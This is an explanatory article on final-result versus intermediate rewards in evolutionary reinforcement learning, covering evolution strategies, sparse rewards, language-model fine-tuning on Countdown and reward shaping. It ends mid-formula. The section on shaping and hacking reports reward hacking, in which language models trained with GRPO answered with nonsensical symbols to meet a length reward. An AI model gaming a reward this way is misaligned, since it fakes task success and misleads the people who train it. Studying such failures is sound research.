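# Final-result rewards and intermediate rewards in evolutionary reinforcement learning

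## How evolutionary methods score a policy

Evolutionary reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, by trying many variants and favouring those that score well. The policy is usually a neural network. The agent may be a simulated robot, the player in a video game or, in work since 2025, a large language model that answers questions. In each case, a designer has to decide what the score measures. An outcome reward depends only on the final result of the task. Intermediate rewards are given for steps, states or skills that the designer thinks will help achieve that result.

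Learning to walk is a standard example. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe two ways to score a simulated walking robot: by its speed towards a destination alone, which over a fixed time amounts to the distance it covers, or by speed plus a bonus for staying upright. The choice can change which of two policies scores higher. Suppose an attempt lasts at most 1,000 time steps and ends early if the robot falls, each metre earns one point, and each upright step earns 0.01. One policy lunges three metres and falls at step 100. Another stands still throughout. On distance alone, the lunging policy gets 3 points and the motionless policy gets 0. With the bonus, the lunging policy gets 4 and the motionless policy gets 10. Lunging is closer to covering ground, but walking also requires balance, and it is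 hard to know in advance which policy is the better starting point.

### From episode to fitness

An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start to the end or the time limit. At each step the policy receives the current state (for the robot, this includes joint angles and speeds) and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, which may be zero. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual version, which multiplies later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less. Fitness is the single number an evolutionary method uses to compare policies, usually the total reward of one episode or the average total of several. The population is the set of policy variants the method scores in one round.

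The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes the process as two loops. In the inner loop, each policy acts in its environment and collects reward. In the outer loop, the algorithm varies the policies, compares their fitness and selects among them. In the basic form of the method, only fitness passes from the inner loop to the outer one, so the outer loop has no record of how the lunging robot covered its three metres.

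One form of the outer loop is a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring policies and makes mutated copies of them. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a very simple one to train game-playing networks with over four million parameters. In each generation, the algorithm kept the top few policies as parents and made each child by adding Gaussian noise to all the parameters of a randomly chosen parent. It also carried the single best policy over unchanged. Because a mediocre policy can score highest by luck, the algorithm ran the top ten for 30 more episodes each before choosing which one to carry over.

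The evolution strategies (ES) that researchers most often compare with other reinforcement learning instead keep one parent policy. The algorithm makes many randomly perturbed variants of the parent, scores them, and moves the parent by a score-weighted average of the perturbations, without keeping any of the variants themselves. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) applied this version to deep networks, and later papers often call it OpenAI-ES after the researchers' employer.

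Hybrid methods add a gradient-based learner. In *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (Khadka and Tumer, 2018), a population of ten policies evolves by fitness while a shared memory stores every step they take, including the rewards. A separate policy trains on this data, and the algorithm periodically copies it into the population in place of the weakest member. If the copy scores badly, selection removes it. Hybrids therefore use what happens within an episode, but selection still depends on the total reward.

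### One update of an evolution strategy

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) simplified ES so they could apply it to language models with billions of parameters. Let θ be the full list of the policy's parameters. One update goes as follows.

1. Draw N noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_N from a standard normal distribution, each with one entry per parameter. Qiu and colleagues used N = 30.
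2. Score each perturbed policy θ + σεₙ to get a reward Rₙ. The constant σ sets the size of the perturbations, and was 0.001 in most of their runs.
3. Convert each reward to a z-score, Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the N rewards.
4. Move the parent: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ, where α is the learning rate.

The update moves the parent in the direction of perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below average. Salimans and colleagues derive that, with raw rewards in place of z-scores, the expected step is proportional to the gradient of the average fitness of variants sampled around θ. This is why Such and colleagues class ES as a gradient method and the genetic algorithm as gradient-free, even though neither needs to differentiate the reward.

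If one of 30 variants succeeds at a task that scores success as 1 and failure as 0, the mean score is 1/30, about 0.033, and the standard deviation is √(1/30 × 29/30), about 0.18. The successful variant gets a z-score of (1 − 0.033)/0.18, or about 5.4, and each failed variant gets about −0.19. The parent therefore moves mostly along the successful variant's perturbation, and very slightly against each of the other 29.

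| Successes among 30 variants | z-score of a success | z-score of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | 5.39 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 29 | 0.19 | −5.39 |
| 30 | no update | – |

When all 30 scores are equal, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so Qiu and colleagues' formula, as printed, divides zero by zero. *ESSAM* (2026), a later paper on fine-tuning language models with ES, adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so every z-score is zero and θ does not change. A genetic algorithm must still choose parents, and with equal scores the choice is arbitrary, so the population drifts.

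### How policy gradients differ

A policy gradient method varies the actions and keeps the policy's parameters fixed during an episode. At each step, the policy gives a probability for each possible action, and the algorithm samples one. After the episode, the algorithm changes the parameters so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Common examples are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers widely use to train language models.

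A walk of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 random choices but produces one result. Some choices helped, some did harm and most made no difference. Working out which did what is called temporal credit assignment, which Pignatelli and colleagues describe as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. PPO estimates how much reward to expect from each state and credits an action with the difference between the reward that followed and this estimate, known as the advantage. GRPO drops the estimate and compares several responses to the same prompt with one another.

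An evolution strategy randomly changes the parent policy's parameters once, before the episode starts, so it doesn't need to assign credit to individual actions. Qiu and colleagues also had their models always pick the most likely next word, so any difference in score between two variants came from the parameters. The algorithm still has to find out which of several billion small parameter changes improved the score, and it does this only by averaging over many perturbations. Salimans and colleagues note that the number of steps this takes can in general grow with the number of parameters, but argue that the effective difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network.

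Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard introductory textbook on reinforcement learning, consider it a weakness that evolutionary methods ignore which states a policy passes through and which actions it selects. In a passage that *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) reproduces, they argue that these methods therefore leave much of the problem's structure unused. Their description is accurate, but how useful the ignored information would be depends on the reward, particularly on whether it is delayed or rare.

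### Delayed reward and rare reward

Papers in this field use "sparse" for both delayed and rare rewards. A delayed reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. A rare reward is one that almost no current policy obtains, even if it would arrive promptly. Milano and Nolfi define sparse rewards as rewards obtained after a sequence of actions, which are delayed rewards, and conclude that they do not hinder evolutionary algorithms.

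Delaying rewards does not change a fitness that is a plain sum of them. If the robot earns 0.01 points at each of 1,000 steps, its fitness is 10. If the environment instead gives all 10 points at the last step, its fitness is still 10, and the evolutionary search proceeds exactly as before. Khadka and Tumer confirmed this on a balancing task. The delay makes the problem much harder for a policy gradient learner, because 999 of its actions now bring no immediate reward.

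An evolution strategy can cope well with a reward that comes at the end of a very long episode, but it learns nothing from a reward that no variant ever reaches. If the robot earns 1 point only for crossing a line 100 metres away, and no variant can yet take more than two steps, all 30 variants score zero and the update is zero. Salimans and colleagues list indifference to sparse or dense rewards among the attractions of black-box methods such as ES, but they also state that some perturbations must occasionally lead to a better return than others for learning to happen. If each variant independently has a 10% chance of success, all 30 fail in about 4% of rounds. That rises to 74% of rounds when the chance is 1%, and to 97% when it is 0.1%.

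### Graded fitness from binary results

A variant's fitness can fall between 0 and 1 even when the reward for each final result is either 1 or 0. If each variant attempts 100 tasks, its average reward can take 101 values, and a variant that solves 15 scores higher than one that solves 12. The search can therefore favor small improvements without the designer rewarding any intermediate steps. For the walking robot, the tasks could be different starting positions or stretches of ground, and for a language model they are different prompts.

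Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out how often such averages still tie. They used mirrored pairs, in which one variant adds a noise vector to the parent and its twin subtracts it, and both answer the same batch of B questions. A pair with equal scores contributes nothing. They estimate the probability of a tie as

q ≈ 1 / √(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)),

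where p is the parent's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the two twins' right and wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, 40% of pairs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters tied when the batch held 4 questions, and 12.5% when it held 32. Across 12 combinations of model and batch size the formula missed the measured rate by 0.02 on average.

The formula also shows where averaging stops helping. Ties become common as p approaches 0, and the batch must grow in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)) to keep q constant. For the same ρ, a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly needs a batch about 250 times as large as a model that answers half of them correctly, and no batch is large enough for a model that answers none correctly.

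Cho and Han found another problem with the z-score. With only two pairs, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, however small the difference behind them, so the parent takes a full-sized step on what may be noise. They trained three sizes of model on two sets of questions with these z-scores, and accuracy collapsed in all six cases. When they used the raw differences instead, none of the six collapsed and five improved. The study is a small preprint that began as a course project, but the ±1 result follows from algebra and doesn't depend on the experiment. At N = 30 the z-score keeps far more information about the relative sizes of the differences, though it still discards their absolute size.

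### Shaping and hacking

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. For example, the upright bonus rewards balance because a robot that can balance may learn to walk more easily. Bai and colleagues present shaping mainly as a remedy for sparse rewards. It can help when rewards are rare because variants that all score zero on the task can still differ in how long they stay upright. However, the fitness score then no longer measures task performance alone, and Milano and Nolfi warn that the effect of a bonus is hard to predict.

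Fitness shaping is easily confused with reward shaping, but it only rescales scores that the algorithm already has. Salimans and colleagues replaced each score with its rank so that one extreme score could not dominate an update. *EA4LLM* (2025), a paper on evolving language models, gives the rule as w = 2 · rank/(N − 1) − 1, so the worst variant gets −1 and the best gets 1. Ranking suits a graded fitness better than a binary one. If only one of 30 variants succeeds, the rule gives the 29 identical failures different weights, from −1 to 0.93 in arbitrary order, unless the program gives tied variants the same rank.

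Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward without doing what its designer wanted. The motionless robot that scores 10 points is a simple example, and Milano and Nolfi saw an evolution strategy produce the same behaviour. Final-result rewards can be hacked too. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a language model for finished answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Some of the models they trained with GRPO learned to reply with a few nonsensical symbols, which were about the right length.

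## The case for scoring only the final result

In evolutionary robotics, which evolves controllers for real and simulated robots, an outcome reward is called an aggregate fitness function. In a 2009 survey, Andrew Nelson, Gregory Barlow and Lefteris Doitsidis sorted the field's fitness functions by how much the designer has to know about the solution in advance. Functions that need a lot of this knowledge reward particular movements or responses. Aggregate functions need the least, and measure only how well the robot performed the task as a whole.

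Distance covered is an aggregate score for the walking robot. A designer who also rewards alternating footsteps assumes that the best gait alternates, so a robot that could get further by hopping would lose points. Nolfi and other roboticists who favour aggregate scores want to put fewer of these guesses into the fitness function and leave more of the solution to the search, which may find something they hadn't thought of. The drawback is that success on the whole task, and therefore any reward, may be rare at first.

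A similar argument applies to language models. Qiu and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one response they print, the numbers are 49, 41 and 73 and the target is 17. The model first tries 49 + 41 − 73, which is correct, but miscalculates the result as 7 and moves on. After several more failed attempts, it finds another correct solution, 49 − (73 − 41). A designer who wanted to reward the steps would have to decide how to score the abandoned attempts, since trying and rejecting combinations is a sensible way to solve the puzzle. With an outcome reward, the designer avoids that decision, but the response gets full marks despite a bad arithmetic mistake.

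Salimans and colleagues saw something like the variety the roboticists hoped for. Their evolution strategy found sideways and backwards gaits for a simulated humanoid, which they never saw from TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a policy gradient method. But this compares two search methods, so it doesn't show that an outcome reward produces more variety than a shaped one.

### Noise and episode length

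Salimans and colleagues also gave a statistical reason why ES can manage without intermediate rewards. ES and policy gradient methods both use random trials to estimate which way to move the parameters, and both estimates are noisy. Their variances are approximately:

- policy gradient: Var[R] · Var[Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ; θ)]
- evolution strategy: Var[R] · Var[∇ log p(θ̃; θ)]

Here R is the return of an episode, aₜ is the action at step t, and θ̃ is the perturbed copy of the parameters θ. Each ∇ log p term is the direction in parameter space that makes a particular random choice more likely. A policy gradient method samples an action at each of T steps, so its estimate contains a sum of T terms. If these are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum grows roughly in proportion to T. ES uses a single perturbation per episode, so its term does not depend on T.

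If the number of decisions in a walk rises from 100 to 1,000, the policy gradient estimate has about ten times the variance, so the learner needs about ten times as many episodes for the same precision. ES needs no more episodes than before, although each one is longer.

For the argument to hold, the return must depend only weakly on any single action, which Salimans and colleagues think is true of any hard problem. The two methods must also explore about equally, so that Var[R] is similar for both, and the policy gradient method must be the simplest kind, which multiplies every action's term by the whole episode's return minus a baseline. Other versions reduce the effective value of T by discounting later rewards or by estimating the value of each state, as PPO does, but both can bias the gradient estimate. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend ES when episodes are long, actions have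 lasting effects and good value estimates are unavailable.

Language models trained with GRPO come fairly close to these conditions. GRPO has no value estimates, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that it gives the same credit to every token (a word or part of a word) in a response. But a response contains fewer real choices than tokens. A token that the model was almost certain to produce adds almost nothing to the sum, so a 1,000-token response may be no noisier than a much shorter episode in which every choice is uncertain.

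Salimans and colleagues tested the ES half of the argument on Pong by varying the frame-skip, which sets how many frames pass between the agent's decisions. With a frame-skip of 1, the agent makes about four times as many decisions per game as with a frame-skip of 4. The learning curves for frame-skips of 1, 2, 3 and 4 looked very similar, and every run converged after around 100 updates. This result fits the theory, but they tested only one game and relied on earlier work for the claim that other methods are sensitive to frame-skip.

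The noise in ES can be large even though it does not grow with T. With Gaussian perturbations, the ES term is ε/σ, which has one entry per parameter, so the total noise grows with the number of parameters. On simulated robots, ES matched TRPO's final score with 0.3 times as much experience on a swimming task, but needed 6.9 times as much for hopping and 7.9 times as much for two-legged walking. On 51 Atari games, ES beat the published results of A3C, another policy gradient method, on 23 and did worse on 28. It used about three times as many frames but a similar amount of computation. The robot tasks give rewards at every step, so they don't test ES where it should have the greatest advantage.

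Using only the total score also reduces communication between parallel workers. If they share their random seeds, they can reconstruct one another's perturbations, so each worker only has to send one number per episode. With 1,440 processor cores, ES trained the humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine.

A later theoretical analysis suggested that none of this would carry over to very large networks. As Qiu and colleagues summarise it, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) found that the complexity of searching over parameters grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the complexity of searching over actions grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the episode length. On this analysis, ES looks like a poor choice for a language model with billions of parameters, even one that produces long responses.

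### The Countdown results

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and GRPO on seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, training them on 200 Countdown problems and testing them on 2,000 others. ES used 30 variants and the same settings for every model, and PPO and GRPO had the same total number of scored responses as ES. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, ES beat PPO and GRPO at two group sizes on all seven models, mostly by wide margins.

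Qiu and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2026. The second version of the paper adds two baselines, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, both using VERL, a standard library for training language models. Dr. GRPO is a variant that changes how GRPO normalises its updates. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test problems, using the best PPO or GRPO result in each version.

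| Model | Before training | Best PPO/GRPO, first version | Best PPO/GRPO, second version | ES | ES lead, first → second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 13.9 → 0.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 22.5 → 6.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 | 28.0 → 16.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 | 11.7 → 9.3 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 | 2.3 → 1.9 |
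| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 12.2 → 3.8 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 | 9.9 → 9.9 |

ES still has the highest score for every model, but its average lead falls by about half, from 14.4 points to 7.0. With a better implementation, policy gradients nearly match ES on the smallest model, which the first version suggested they could not train at all. The remaining gap of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard error of about 1.1 points from testing two models on 2,000 problems each. That error is much too small to explain ES's lead of 16.7 points on the 3B model.

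Further tuning might narrow the gaps again. Qiu and colleagues report searching for good settings for the older baselines, but not for the VERL baselines, which used standard settings. They did not tune ES separately for each model either. The second version's abstract no longer lists sample efficiency among the advantages of ES.

Countdown mostly tests outcome rewards, but it also gives some credit for format. The printed response scores 1 for its format and 1 for its answer, but its total reward is 1.1, which suggests that correct formatting is worth a tenth as much as a correct answer. A variant that learns to format its answer properly can therefore score higher before it solves any problems. More importantly, none of the runs rewarded intermediate steps towards a solution. All the learning methods compared used essentially the same kind of reward, so the experiment cannot show whether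 ES would have done better or worse with rewards for good steps.

The lead is also specific to Countdown. On standard mathematics tests, Qiu and colleagues describe ES only as competitive with three published models that other groups trained with policy gradients. ES also raised a 3B model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, and a 14B model's accuracy on the ARC-AGI pattern puzzles from 0.2% to 29.5%. However, they report no policy gradient results for these two tasks.

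### Why a pretrained model helps

A language model has already learned a lot before fine-tuning starts, so it may sometimes earn a reward that a random network would almost never get. The smallest Qwen model solved 0.1% of Countdown problems before training. If each of 30 variants attempts all 200 training problems, one round contains 6,000 attempts, and about six should succeed at that rate. The 7B model, which started at 31.2%, should get nearly 1,900 right.

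ES also combines these successes differently from GRPO. At a success rate of 0.1%, GRPO's responses to a given problem usually all fail, leaving no difference in scores to learn from, while ES compares scores summed over the whole set of problems. This may partly explain why the early GRPO runs barely improved the smallest model. Rare successes don't make learning impossible for GRPO, though, because it reached 13.0% in VERL with groups of only eight.

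Pretraining may also put better policies close to the starting parameters. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Yulu Gan, who also worked on the Countdown paper, and Phillip Isola argue that models specialised for different tasks are dense around a pretrained model's parameters. If so, random perturbations of those parameters should often find improvements.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) perturbed a 7B Qwen model in 300 random directions, at several sizes, and scored each variant on 800 Sudoku or Countdown problems. Before fine-tuning, perturbations hardly changed the average score, but the spread of scores grew roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation. A substantial fraction of variants therefore beat the original model.

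If improvements are denser around larger models, larger models should need fewer variants, and Ba and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained three Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with populations of 8 to 64 variants. After 300 updates, using 16 variants instead of 64 lowered the average reward by 0.035 for the 0.5B model, but by only 0.005 for the 1.5B model and 0.003 for the 3B model. However, the larger models were already getting rewards above 0.8, so they also had less left to learn.

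Without pretraining, success can still be common enough for final-result rewards to work. Dailey and colleagues also trained a small image classifier from random parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using only 16 variants. Random guessing gets about one digit in ten right, so even an untrained network earns some reward.

### When every variant is worse than its parent

As fine-tuning continues, random perturbations stop improving the model. In Dailey and colleagues' experiments, perturbations were clearly lowering the average score by update 100. By update 500 on Sudoku, variants made with perturbations of the size used in training scored several standard deviations below their parent. The share of variants that beat the parent fell to around zero, yet the parent kept improving. This happened with two language models and with the digit classifier.

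Suppose the parent scores 80%, its 30 variants average 60%, and the best variant scores 66%. The z-score compares the variants only with one another, so the best variant gets a large positive weight even though it is worse than the parent. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations have almost the same length, so the variants tend to lose a similar amount by moving away from the parent. Subtracting the mean removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences contain information about which directions are better.

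To check this, Dailey and colleagues scored the same 300 directions at different distances from the parent. Directions that scored relatively well at a small distance tended to do so at a larger one, even where all the variants were worse than the parent. The correlation weakened as the gap between the two distances grew.

The update can then move in a good direction without going as far as the perturbations do. A perturbation has a length of about σ√d, where d is the number of parameters, while the update has a length of about α√(d/N). With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30, the update is about one eleventh as long as a perturbation. They model the loss from moving away from the parent as proportional to the square of the distance, so the update's loss is 1/120 of the average variant's. In the example above, that is about 0.17 percentage points instead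 of 20. The parent improves if it gains more than this from moving in a better direction.

Averaging over more variants shrinks the random part of the update but not the useful part. In the simplest version of the model, where reward changes linearly and there is no other noise, the useful part has an expected length of α regardless of the number of variants, N. The random part has a length of α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and 30 variants, the random part is still about 15,000 times as long as the useful part, but most of the random movement has little effect on the score.

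Dailey and colleagues tested the value of averaging by moving the parent only toward the best of the 30 variants, with the step scaled to the usual length. The model still improved, but less than with the full average.

They also considered why smaller perturbations don't work better. Their model gives the useful part of the update as

α‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + (σ²/2) · tr[Q²] + σ_ξ²/σ²),

where g is the gradient of the reward, Q is a matrix that describes its curvature, and σ_ξ measures small-scale jumps in the score. If σ is too large, the curvature term dominates. If σ is too small, the jumps hide the difference between good and bad directions. On Sudoku, perturbations of 0.0001 and 0.00025 produced more variants that beat the parent, but less progress over the whole run than perturbations of 0.001.

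Scoring answers only as right or wrong creates such jumps, because a tiny change in the parameters can flip an answer. Scoring each variant on more problems reduces the effect of each flip. This reduction was especially strong in these experiments, because every variant answered the same 800 problems at every update.

The results show that an outcome reward has to distinguish better variants from worse ones, but no variant has to beat the parent. A genetic algorithm that carries its best policy over unchanged would stall in the same situation, because no mutation of this size would replace the parent. The study is not an independent check of the original results, because most of its authors also worked on the Countdown paper or belong to the same company laboratory.

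### Independent tests

Other groups have not reproduced the large advantage over policy gradients that Qiu and colleagues reported for ES. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared ES with GRPO on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, using a 1.5B Qwen model and a 1B Llama model. ES came within three or four percentage points of GRPO. Both studies used VERL for GRPO, but Abdi, Gupta and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the disagreement.

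Ba and colleagues, at other universities and a company laboratory, compared the two methods using matched amounts of computation. ES does not need to calculate gradients, which takes a lot of computation, so they gave it 32 variants for every 8 responses GRPO generated. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on harder mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six tasks for the first three models and on four mathematics tests for the last. Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct, and Pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is.

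| Model | Pass@1: before / GRPO / ES | Pass@32: before / GRPO / ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3B | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

GRPO had the higher Pass@1 for all four models. ES left the 7B model slightly worse than before, including on GSM8K itself, where its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 91.0%. However, ES had the higher Pass@32 for all four. Ba and colleagues argue that GRPO concentrates on a narrower range of responses, while ES preserves more of the ways the original model could reach a correct answer.

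The Pass@32 results call for some caution. One of the six tasks, GPQA, consists of multiple-choice science questions with four options, so 32 random guesses would almost always include the right one. The mathematics tests used for the DeepSeek model avoid this problem, but two of them have only 30 questions each. ES beat GRPO by one question on one of these and lost by one on the other. Its advantage was clearer on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where it scored 98.2% and GRPO scored 96.8%.

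Researchers have also improved the efficiency of ES for language models. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, credit Sarkar and colleagues' EGGROLL method with making ES more practical at large scale by giving the perturbations a simpler, low-rank structure. This makes trying many variants more efficient, but it doesn't settle which kind of reward to give them.

Training on one outcome can also damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Abdi and colleagues found that ES caused significantly more forgetting of earlier abilities than GRPO. According to Hoy and colleagues, Abdi's group attributed this to larger changes spread across more of the parameters. Ba and colleagues confirmed that ES moves parameters much further, 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO in their runs. But they found that ES mostly preserved performance on tasks outside the training set,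 and they could undo most of the small parameter changes without losing much of the improvement.

Ba and colleagues think the earlier result reflects overfitting, because it came from a small training set, one model and one test of forgetting. Their own evidence is broader, but it doesn't cover a model that learns a long series of new tasks. Much of the movement under ES is random drift in directions that barely affect the current reward. A direction that makes no difference to Countdown could still matter for another task, and a reward based only on Countdown answers doesn't penalize movement in that direction.

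## The case for adding intermediate rewards

The language models in the Countdown experiments could solve a few problems before training, so some variants earned a reward from the first round. A robot controller that starts with random parameters may earn none. If its designer rewards only opening a door, and no policy in the population ever touches the handle, they all score zero and selection can't favor any of them. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. *The Case for Engineering the Evolution of Robot Controllers*, by Silva, Duarte and colleagues, lists it first among the issues that have stopped evolutionary robotics from scaling to complex real-world tasks.

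### How long the first success takes

Suppose each variant succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the algorithm scores N variants per generation. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 30, the chance of at least one success in a generation is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, so the average wait for the first success is about 34 generations. Half of runs have a success by generation 24, but about 5% go 100 generations without one.

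A larger population finds a success in fewer generations but doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed. With 30 variants per generation, the search takes about 34 generations on average, or about 1,000 episodes, which is 1/p. With 1,440 variants, the chance of a success in each generation rises to 76%, but the search still needs at least 1,000 episodes on average. If p is one in a million, it needs at least a million episodes on average.

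The calculation assumes that p stays the same until the first success. This holds for an evolution strategy, but in a genetic algorithm the population drifts, so p may rise or fall by chance. One success also doesn't guarantee progress, because an evolution strategy moves the parent only part of the way along the successful perturbation, and the next generation may contain no successes.

Intermediate rewards can help because a rare result often depends on several more common ones. Suppose opening the door takes three skills: reaching the handle, turning it and pulling. If a random variant has an independent 10% chance of managing each one, it opens the door one time in a thousand. But if the designer also rewards reaching the handle, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 variants earns a reward in the first generation. Once the population can reach the handle reliably, each variant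 again has a 10% chance of turning it. It then takes about one generation for some variant to first manage each new skill, instead of 34 for one to manage all three together.

Real skills are rarely independent, and intermediate rewards only work if the designer has picked the right skills to reward. If leaning isn't one of them, a robot that could open a door by leaning on it would get no credit until the door opened.

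### Changing the goal or helping the search

*Beyond black-box optimization* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2014) reviews the ways roboticists influence selection and divides them into goal refiners, which change what counts as a good solution, and process helpers, which are meant to make the search more efficient without changing the best solution. In the lecture *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics*, Doncieux (2014) explained that fitness both defines the goal and guides the search.

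The same reward can belong to either group. If the designer of the walking robot cares only about distance, the bonus for staying upright is a process helper. If the robot will carry glassware, staying upright is part of the job, and the bonus is a goal refiner. The designer may then prefer a robot that covers less ground but never falls.

Doncieux and Mouret also classify methods by whether the designer must know how to solve the task. The designer needs that knowledge to choose the upright bonus, but not to reward individuals for behaving differently from the rest of the population.

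The division between goal refiners and process helpers depends on what the designer intended. Doncieux and Mouret acknowledge in a note that some process helpers may accidentally change the best solution, but they still count these as process helpers unless someone has clearly identified the change. A bonus classified as a process helper is therefore not necessarily harmless.

### Adding bonuses

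The simplest remedy is to reward steps that usually come before success. The designer can choose these steps by hand or take them from earlier runs, as Doncieux did. His simulated robot had to collect balls in an arena that also contained a basket, a switch and a door. After one evolutionary run, he took the best policy and its ancestors and recorded the situations they had met. He gave each situation a value equal to the average final reward of the policies that had met it. For example, if a successful policy and one failed ancestor had met a situation, its value was 0.5.

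Doncieux then evolved new policies on a similar task with three separate scores: the number of balls collected, how much the policy's behaviour differed from that of others, and the highest value among the recorded situations that it reached. A policy that collected no balls could still get 0.5 on the third score. The algorithm did not add the scores together, so the third score could not simply outweigh the number of balls. It used a population of 200 for up to 4,000 generations. As controls, Doncieux ran the search without the third score and with random values in place of the recorded ones. He concluded that useful knowledge can emerge from analysing successes and failures. However, the method needs an earlier run that succeeded, so it can't solve the bootstrap problem for the first task.

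The size of a bonus also matters. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) tested this in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every step. The agent had to move along a chain of 60 states to a goal at the far end. It lost 1 point for most steps and gained 1 for reaching the goal. Sowerby and colleagues then added 19 evenly spaced subgoals. When the agent lost 0.7 points instead of 1 at each subgoal, it learned more slowly than without subgoal rewards. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal.

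Another experiment used about 10 million random reward functions in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. Only 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the intended policy the best one. Even among these, learning speed varied considerably. Designers don't choose rewards at random, but the result shows how easily a reward can favour the wrong policy.

These results come from a method that learns from every step. An evolutionary method uses only the total reward from each episode, so the order of the rewards matters less than whether a policy that gets further along the chain also earns a higher total.

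### Making the task harder in stages

Another remedy, called incremental evolution, is to start with an easier fitness function. The designer chooses a series of functions that ends with the one for the real task, and decides how many generations to spend on each. The population from one stage becomes the starting population for the next.

In the 1990s, Inman Harvey, Philip Husbands and Dave Cliff evolved a controller for a robot that steered by vision. They rewarded it first for reaching a large target, then a small one and finally a moving one. The controller evolved in only a few generations and worked well on a real robot.

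Each stage of training can have its own outcome reward, such as 1 point for reaching the target, without any rewards for intermediate steps. The larger target makes success more common. If it raises each variant's chance of success from 1% to 10%, the chance that at least one of 30 variants succeeds rises from 26% to 96%. The designer doesn't have to say how the robot should approach the target, but must assume that reaching a large target is good practice for reaching a small one.

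The designer can also mistime the move to the next stage. If it comes too early, nearly every policy may fail, which brings back the bootstrap problem. If it comes too late, the search wastes episodes on a task it has already solved, and the population may become specialised in that task.

Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen (2015), in *Evolution of Hybrid Robotic Controllers for Complex Tasks*, split the task into parts instead of starting with easier versions of it. They keep dividing the task until they can evolve a controller for each part or program one by hand, and then combine the controllers in a hierarchy. This deals with the bootstrap problem because each evolutionary run gets a task easy enough to start on, but the designer determines much of the solution's structure.

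### Fading the bonuses out

A designer can also use intermediate rewards early in training and gradually remove them. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, did this with simulated animals that compete in pairs. In one game, each animal tries to reach a line behind its opponent. In the other, a form of sumo, it tries to push its opponent out of the ring or knock it over. The reward is

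R = κR_d + (1 − κ)R_s, with κ = max((T_t − t)/T_t, 0).

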